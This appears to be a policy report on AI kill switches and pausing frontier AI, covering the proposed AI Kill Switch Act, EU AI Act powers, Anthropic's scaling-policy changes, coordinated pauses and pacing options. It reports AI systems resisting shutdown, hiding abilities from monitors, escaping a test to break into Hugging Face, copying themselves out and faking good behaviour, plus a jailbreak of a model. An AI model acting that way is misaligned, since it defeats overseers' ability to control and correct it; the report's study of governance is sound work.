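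The most severe measures are too destructive to serve as hedges. Shutting down power grids could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. He also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at that level, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. His framework does not cover how to detect or confirm an incident, although officials would need very strong confirmation before taking such a step.

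### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would give emergency powers over AI to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

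The sponsor's 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have been worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. CISA would update these definitions every year. The revenue test could leave out new models, since a model has no revenue from the previous year in its first year on sale. CISA could close that gap by counting a company's models together.

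Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they would also have to be able to throttle it. Under the draft, however, the department only has to "consider" requiring a graduated set of measures, which includes throttling, disabling a function and moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

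The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of these incidents has occurred outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
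- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which keeps even a full shutdown reversible, and notify users as far as practicable. The government would then check that the company had complied. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law's general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an order.

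Three of the four conditions require no deaths or damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act early. But they are broad. An agent that ignores an instruction and does some other task might count as pursuing an unintended goal if that condition is read literally. Proportionality would then be the main protection against an excessive response. However, the Secretary could not issue an order on evidence of a credible risk alone, so Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, which led to the suspension in June, would probably not have qualified.

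The July attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under the draft bill either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft may not address such a case because it is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's systems, but the bill would still not clearly cover the unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three to five days after gaining internet access.

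In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which may help. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has also worked on a kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc reported in September that senators did not expect it to advance (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

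### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a law in force that allows graduated interventions. Alex Goryachev notes that since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to seek measures as strong as withdrawing a general-purpose model from the EU market.

The AI Act also provides weaker steps. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission asks, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

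| | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for acting | A listed incident has occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Strongest step | Shutting the system down | Withdrawing or recalling the model in the EU |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Fixed end date for a measure | None | None |

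For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. The American penalty would reach that amount after 75 days.

The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, which the American bill allows only for some incidents. But under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while withdrawal, the strongest step, only has to meet the vaguer general condition of being necessary and appropriate. The process suits a risk that develops over months better than an attack that takes days, and a model withdrawn from the EU market could keep running elsewhere.

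### Testing the triggers on real incidents

Critics of kill-switch laws doubt that anyone has defined when to use a kill switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lawmakers can write definitions, as Lieu and Moran have, but those definitions may still miss the incidents that matter.

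Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. For example, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The new criteria similarly escalate some incidents before they cause harm, such as when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model.

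The researchers then asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation in each of ten incidents, and if so, when and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details of the incidents to see what would change the answers.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of AI training data |
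| Alert other countries | A database exposed by a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use ricin; a credible warning that nobody passed on; military targeting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. At the peak of the deepfake incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, yet each image might count as only moderately serious. Assessors could identify this incident under the criteria only because they were allowed to group related cases. Even then, when they applied the written severity scale strictly, the incident did not reach the severe level in any single category, because the scale did not adequately describe lost dignity or psychological distress.

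Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's reporting rules and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, mostly don't require a company to report a danger until harm has happened. The European Commission may therefore have the power to act early but not learn of a danger in time to use it. One of SB 53's thresholds is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds, but neither has a rule for adding up the harm from smaller incidents.

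Some harms have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, though this does not mean the chatbot caused them. Such a figure would either always exceed a fixed threshold or never reach it. At the Pinatubo volcano in 1992, alert Level 5 similarly lost much of its meaning after staying in force for months. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with fraud.

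The test is limited because the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. Nearly all the cases were already notable, so the test could not measure how often the criteria would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. Discarding a case was not necessarily a mistake, since a local plot may need police rather than an international response, and the framework excludes military uses where existing rules exclude them.

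Even with a good trigger, officials have to choose which step to take. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, recommend asking where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who controls it and how to check that it worked. Blocking an account may stop a criminal who uses a public model, but stopping an agent that has escaped its developer's systems may require several companies to act together. Some narrow tools already exist, such as a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

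### Making a shutdown less costly

A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that it could disrupt daily work around the world. The International Center for Law & Economics' *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes a much stronger claim in its title. Shutting down AI at a hospital or power company because of a false alarm could do serious damage, and officials who know this may wait too long when the alarm is real.

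Backup systems are the best reply to this objection. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on a fallback for every critical use, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and to write it into their contracts along with the developer's right to restrict the service. Goryachev adds that a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own connection to that model, so it should settle who is responsible for the rest before signing a contract.

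Suppose a shutdown would cost users $400 million whether or not an alarm is real, and would prevent $1 billion in damage if it is. Officials should shut the system down only if the expected damage prevented exceeds the cost, which requires a chance of danger above 40%. If backup systems reduce the cost to $100 million, the threshold falls to 10%, and an official who puts the chance at 20% should act instead of waiting.

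In the worked example at the start, paying to make one later stop cheaper was a poor choice. A backup can be a better investment because it can be used in every later alarm and in ordinary outages. It may be a no-regret measure for a hospital that would need a backup anyway.

Fallbacks can also fail. An earlier version of a model may have the same flaw as the current one, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw both. Staff who have not done a job by hand for years may do it badly in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues think that in some cases, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start could be safer than relying on a backup.

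### Misuse of the power

Officials might use a shutdown order to punish a company they dislike. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* cites the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a federal judge found was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A government that can already pressure a company this way might abuse a broader power over its products.

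The Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The Secretary would have to name a listed incident and report to Congress, and the company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court. But the two officials the Secretary must consult also serve the president. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Like the suspension in June, an order would have no end date, so officials would not have to justify renewing it.

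Supporters can reply that the government already has a similar power with fewer conditions. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that the government has enormous power but no coherent legal standard for using it. A law that lists qualifying incidents and grants a right of appeal would be an improvement if it replaced that power. But the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export controls in place, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions might use those controls instead.

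### Copies and computers out of reach

None of these powers works well on a model that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

Governments could instead try to act on the computers. Feldgoise and colleagues describe options from disconnecting a single chip to an entire data centre. Axios reports a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would stop working without valid authorisation. Such chips would take years to replace the ones in use and would be an obvious target for hackers.

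*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity quickly. Officials might not know where the system was running. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should give the order instead of how to carry it out.

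Officials could fix some of these problems in advance by mapping large data centres, settling who has legal authority and practising a shutdown. Even then, a shutdown would not reach copies of a model on private computers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of the most capable models keep control over access to those models.

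## Conditions for slowing AI development, agreed in advance

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act after a listed incident. Since 2023, AI companies have made promises meant to take effect earlier, before they release a dangerous model or even finish training it. Usually, a company promises that if a model can do some dangerous thing, it will not go ahead without certain safeguards. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind, and in February 2026 it dropped the part about pausing.

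### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In its main example, the tripwire, or "if", is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

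The commitment avoids an early halt because it requires little more than testing while models are far from the tripwire. It is supposed to avoid a late halt because the developer knows in advance which safeguards it will need and can start building them. People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same rule. It requires strong safeguards only if models reach the tripwire, so someone who expects that next year can agree to it along with someone who thinks it will never happen.

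Nobody can test the tripwire directly, since that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Researchers could have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests instead consist of questions about chemistry or biology, and answering these is easier for a model than guiding a novice through the work. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers therefore need to leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

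The buffer may have to be large. Suppose the relevant ability of a company's models doubles every four months, a thorough test takes six months and new safeguards take another six. The ability grows eightfold in that year, so the company has to start testing when its models have an eighth of the dangerous ability. If it waits until they have half, they will reach the dangerous level in four months, eight months before the safeguards are ready.

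By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

### What happened when banks had binding triggers

US bank regulators have worked under a similar rule for more than 30 years. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a law on "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to place stricter limits on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes. The table uses one of several capital ratios that a bank has to meet.

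| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stronger orders, such as raising capital, merging or replacing managers |
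| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators normally take over the bank within 90 days |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the rule in 2011, following the wave of bank failures after 2007. Every bank that had gone through the process because of falling capital and then failed had still cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, as a share of the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

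The GAO explained that capital lags behind other signs of trouble. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up first, and they reduce capital only once the bank records the losses. By then it may be too late to save the bank. The GAO found that measures of earnings and liquidity also helped predict failure. Its comparison doesn't prove that the rule was useless, because a bank that raised capital to escape the limits and survived would not be among the failures. Regulators told the GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

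Silicon Valley Bank, a more extreme case, still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. At the end of 2022 its capital ratio was about 16%, far above the 10% it needed for that top category. But interest rates had risen, and the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital. Its parent company had about $16 billion in equity and $212 billion in assets. Subtracting the loss, and ignoring tax, leaves equity of roughly 0.5% of assets, well below the 2% threshold for a takeover. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

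The 1991 law had largely stopped officials from using their discretion to delay a decision, which was what worried Congress, but it could not make them act on a danger that the chosen number did not measure.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic would stop making its models more capable, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for their level. It compared the approach to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached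 ASL-3.

Later versions relaxed several of the requirements:

| Version | What Anthropic relaxed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold buffer; a broader exception if a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
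| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause |

Anthropic had good reasons for some of these changes. It found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and it removed the sixfold buffer because nobody could say with confidence how large a buffer should be. It also added requirements, including a threshold for models that speed up AI research. But outsiders could easily miss what Anthropic had removed. The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned its early promise about ASL-4.

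The policy did lead to action that month. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its new model would be of little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers trained to block requests for such help, without waiting for proof that the danger was real. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the later rewrite of the policy, believes that without something like it the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. He is judging his own employer, but his view is plausible because the work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a shared target.

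Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by well-resourced states is now mostly a recommendation for the industry. The company must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in limited circumstances.

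Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. One careless competitor close behind would rule out both. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

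Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. This resembles the banks' problem, since the most informative measurement describes a situation that has already changed.

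The second reason was that the US government had moved towards favouring growth and competition, whereas Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. The third was that one company could not meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

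Even a perfect test could put the people who apply it under pressure to reach a particular result. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he did not want its assessors to work under that pressure.

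Any trigger has this weakness if the response would hurt the people who interpret the measurement. A struggling bank has a similar reason to put off recording its losses. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line, or by making the first response milder, such as a two-week delay. Instead it removed most of the consequences of crossing the line. That should make its reports more honest, but it also means that Anthropic can report a high risk without having to stop anything.

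### The critics' answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise to pause, but complains that people had relied on that promise. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would, but both think it should lose trust for going back on its promise.

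Anthropic argues in its defence that the policy always allowed revisions and exceptions. Karnofsky concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The exceptions were also narrower than the new rule. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

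In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would break, and they value the new reports, which also cover some models used only inside Anthropic. But they expect a report of unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told TIME that the change put Anthropic's safety plans into "triage mode", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

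The timing supports the critics. The pause commitment was easy to keep while the thresholds were far away. By February 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company withdrew the commitment when it was becoming likely to matter, which is when people who disagreed about the danger had most reason to want it.

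### Warning signs from outside the company

Mengesha (March 2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises these policies from a different direction, drawing on robust decision-making, the method used on the Colorado River. Mengesha credits the companies with clear internal triggers for tightening their safeguards, but the triggers mostly concern what a company's own model can do in a test. They do not respond to signs from outside the company, such as rising harm to vulnerable users, and the policies do not specify how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would adapt together if prevention failed. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but cannot improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

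The July attack on Hugging Face bore out much of this criticism, since OpenAI had no published rule for such an incident.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

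An advantage of the proposal is that participants only have to say what they would do in each scenario, not agree on how likely it is. But the proposal is untested, and a company that doesn't want to commit itself could file a vague plan. The bonds would help only if the triggers were specific enough for an outsider to tell when a company had ignored one.

### Pausing together

If a company's main reason for not pausing is that its rivals would continue, the obvious remedy is for them to pause together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

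1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers are told, and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme pauses only the related work, so companies could continue the rest. It also has a stand-down rule, which Lutnick's order on Fable 5 lacked. But it depends on the tests, and companies would have more reason to dispute a failed test if the failure stopped the whole industry.

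A simple game shows why the companies would have to check on each other. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race, and score the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 for each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| **Company races** | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two AI labs would both be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement they race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry this way.

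Suppose they agree to slow down, and a company that cheats is caught with probability q. If it is caught, its rival starts racing too and both score 1. Cheating then scores 4 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if q is above one third. If racing ahead alone were worth 20 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch about 89% of cheating. Companies that expect the winner to gain enormous power therefore need much better verification than companies competing for ordinary profits.

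Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes today's industry, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. Verification cannot persuade a company that would rather race even when everyone else slows down, so only a government could make it stop.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agreed to pause might also be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they can condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

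| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies agree to pause together | High |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| A law requires the tests and pauses | Largely disappears |

Felstead points out that duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable but would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence when an engineers' association claimed that competitive bidding endangered the public. A court might treat catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it before anyone knew whether a court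 would.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants new guidance to cover safety. He does not want a general antitrust exemption, which is sensible because a few dominant companies could use "safety" as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law requiring pauses would be a cleaner solution than new guidance.

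### The June offer and the July letter

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal research institute, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute expected Anthropic to slow or briefly halt its work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to take part, each with a way to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasts the essay with a report published a day earlier, in which OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules.

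The offer committed Anthropic to very little, because nobody could yet verify such a pause. It was still more useful than a general statement of concern, because a rival or a government can now propose a way to verify one and find out whether Anthropic will accept it.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and governance needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), which made it easier for people who thought a slowdown premature to sign.

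Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures and reproduces a rough count for three companies: 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit. These signatories made up about 4% of the three companies' staff, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees think. But they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, who have a say in how fast their companies develop AI.

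### Four ways to pace the frontier

A few days later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests how the government might do it. The group describes its ideas as tentative and based on less than a week's work.

| Option | What the government would require | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could store up data for later training |
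| Shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older research tools | Companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a cap | The estimates are subjective, and companies would press for low ones |

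The AI Futures Project would generally begin with the pause, because it is the easiest to enforce. It would then let some training resume under either the second or the third option, and eventually under the risk limit. This reverses the order at Pinatubo, where officials began with a small step. It is closer to OpenAI's response after 20 July, when the company stopped a wide range of work and restored it job by job. Companies could keep earning money from existing models throughout, so the pause would cost them less than a shutdown.

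Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. They could avoid having to make this distinction by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company would then have little reason to do capability research under a safety label, since its competitors could use the results.

The nine-month rule would have the most effect when progress is fastest. If models' ability doubles once a year, a nine-month-old model has about 59% of the ability of a new one. If it doubles every three months, the older model has 12.5%. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule because it would have little downside if they are right.

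The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative risk limit of about a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. With three companies, that adds up to about 40% over 17 months. The project calls this level enormously high and contrasts it with the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is so high because the example assumes that full speed would carry a 75% risk and that the United States would slow down only as much as it could while staying ahead of China.

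### Prepare, halt or keep going

Those who want to build the option first argue that it will be too late to start once a slowdown is urgent. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, does not know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. In the worked example at the start, preparation was valuable mainly when the full measure had a long lead time. That applies to an international pause, which would need inspectors, technical methods and agreements between governments. It applies less within the United States, where the AI Futures Project thinks the government could require a slowdown today with little preparation, so a lack of tools is a weaker excuse for delay there.

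Others want AI development to halt now. Leahy and Gabe wrote in 2023 that AI companies were using scaling policies to "safety-wash" their work by implying there was an acceptable way to continue. They put the chance that everyone dies if development does not stop at more than 10%. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what conditions for pausing a careful person would have written in 2020. One might have been that an AI appears to deceive its developers or fakes good behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should already have paused.

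The changes to Anthropic's policy make this argument stronger than it looked in 2023, because they show how a company can change a condition for slowing down as its models come close to meeting it. A large enough possible loss can also make an immediate halt the best choice. In the worked example, stopping at once was best only if the danger was more than 25% likely. If the possible loss is 50,000 instead of 500, that threshold falls to about 0.3%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has little reason to settle for a partial step.

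But the example assumed that a full stop removes the danger. A halt by one company would not remove it, and a halt by all of them would need the agreement or law that supporters of preparation want to build. A reader replying to Leahy and Gabe also objected to their charge of dishonesty, arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all they can get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants development to stop, welcomed the July letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but thought the letter badly understated the danger.

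One argument against slowing down is that it would hand the lead to the least careful developers. Anthropic warns that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that a company that paused now would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks the leader in a race can most credibly propose ending it. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear slowing down would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they learn from American models and might steal them.

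The fear of losing the lead is a much stronger argument against a company stopping alone for years than against a short pause. A company that is six months ahead can stop for two months and still be ahead, as Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead implies. Karnofsky thought the old policy might require a company to stop alone for years, and in February he did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. That summer, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks, and neither waited for the other to agree.

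## When partial steps bought time and when they only delayed

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, while the tiered cuts at Lake Mead have lasted years. How long a partial step lasts is a poor guide to its value, which depends mostly on what it slows and what people get done before it ends.

| Step | What it slowed | Trigger | Undone? | Use of the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
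| Pinatubo: evacuation in widening circles | Not the volcano, but fewer people were in its path | Five alert levels | Yes, from September 1991 | Moving people and planning larger evacuations | Thousands of lives saved, several hundred deaths |
| Guadeloupe: evacuation within days | Not the volcano, but fewer people were in its path | Expert judgement | Yes, after four months | Monitoring, a new danger map, an outside review | No major eruption, heavy economic cost |
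| Mallards: yearly season packages | Hunting deaths | Counts of ducks and ponds | Adjustable every year | Annual surveys | Liberal seasons since 1998, little learned about hunting |
| Colorado River: tiered cuts | The fall of Lake Mead | Lake levels | Eased when the lake rises | Temporary savings, some lasting improvements | Reservoirs still working, no deal on permanent cuts |
| 737 MAX: directive to pilots | Very little | None for grounding | Replaced by a grounding after four months | Work on new software | A second crash, 157 deaths |
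| Mythos Preview: restricted release | Attackers' access to one model | Anthropic's judgement | Partly, with Fable 5 in June | Software repairs | Fast repairs at some companies, a growing open-source backlog |
| Fable 5: suspension | All use of one model | A reported jailbreak | Yes, after 19 days | A stricter classifier | Service restored, with more false alarms |
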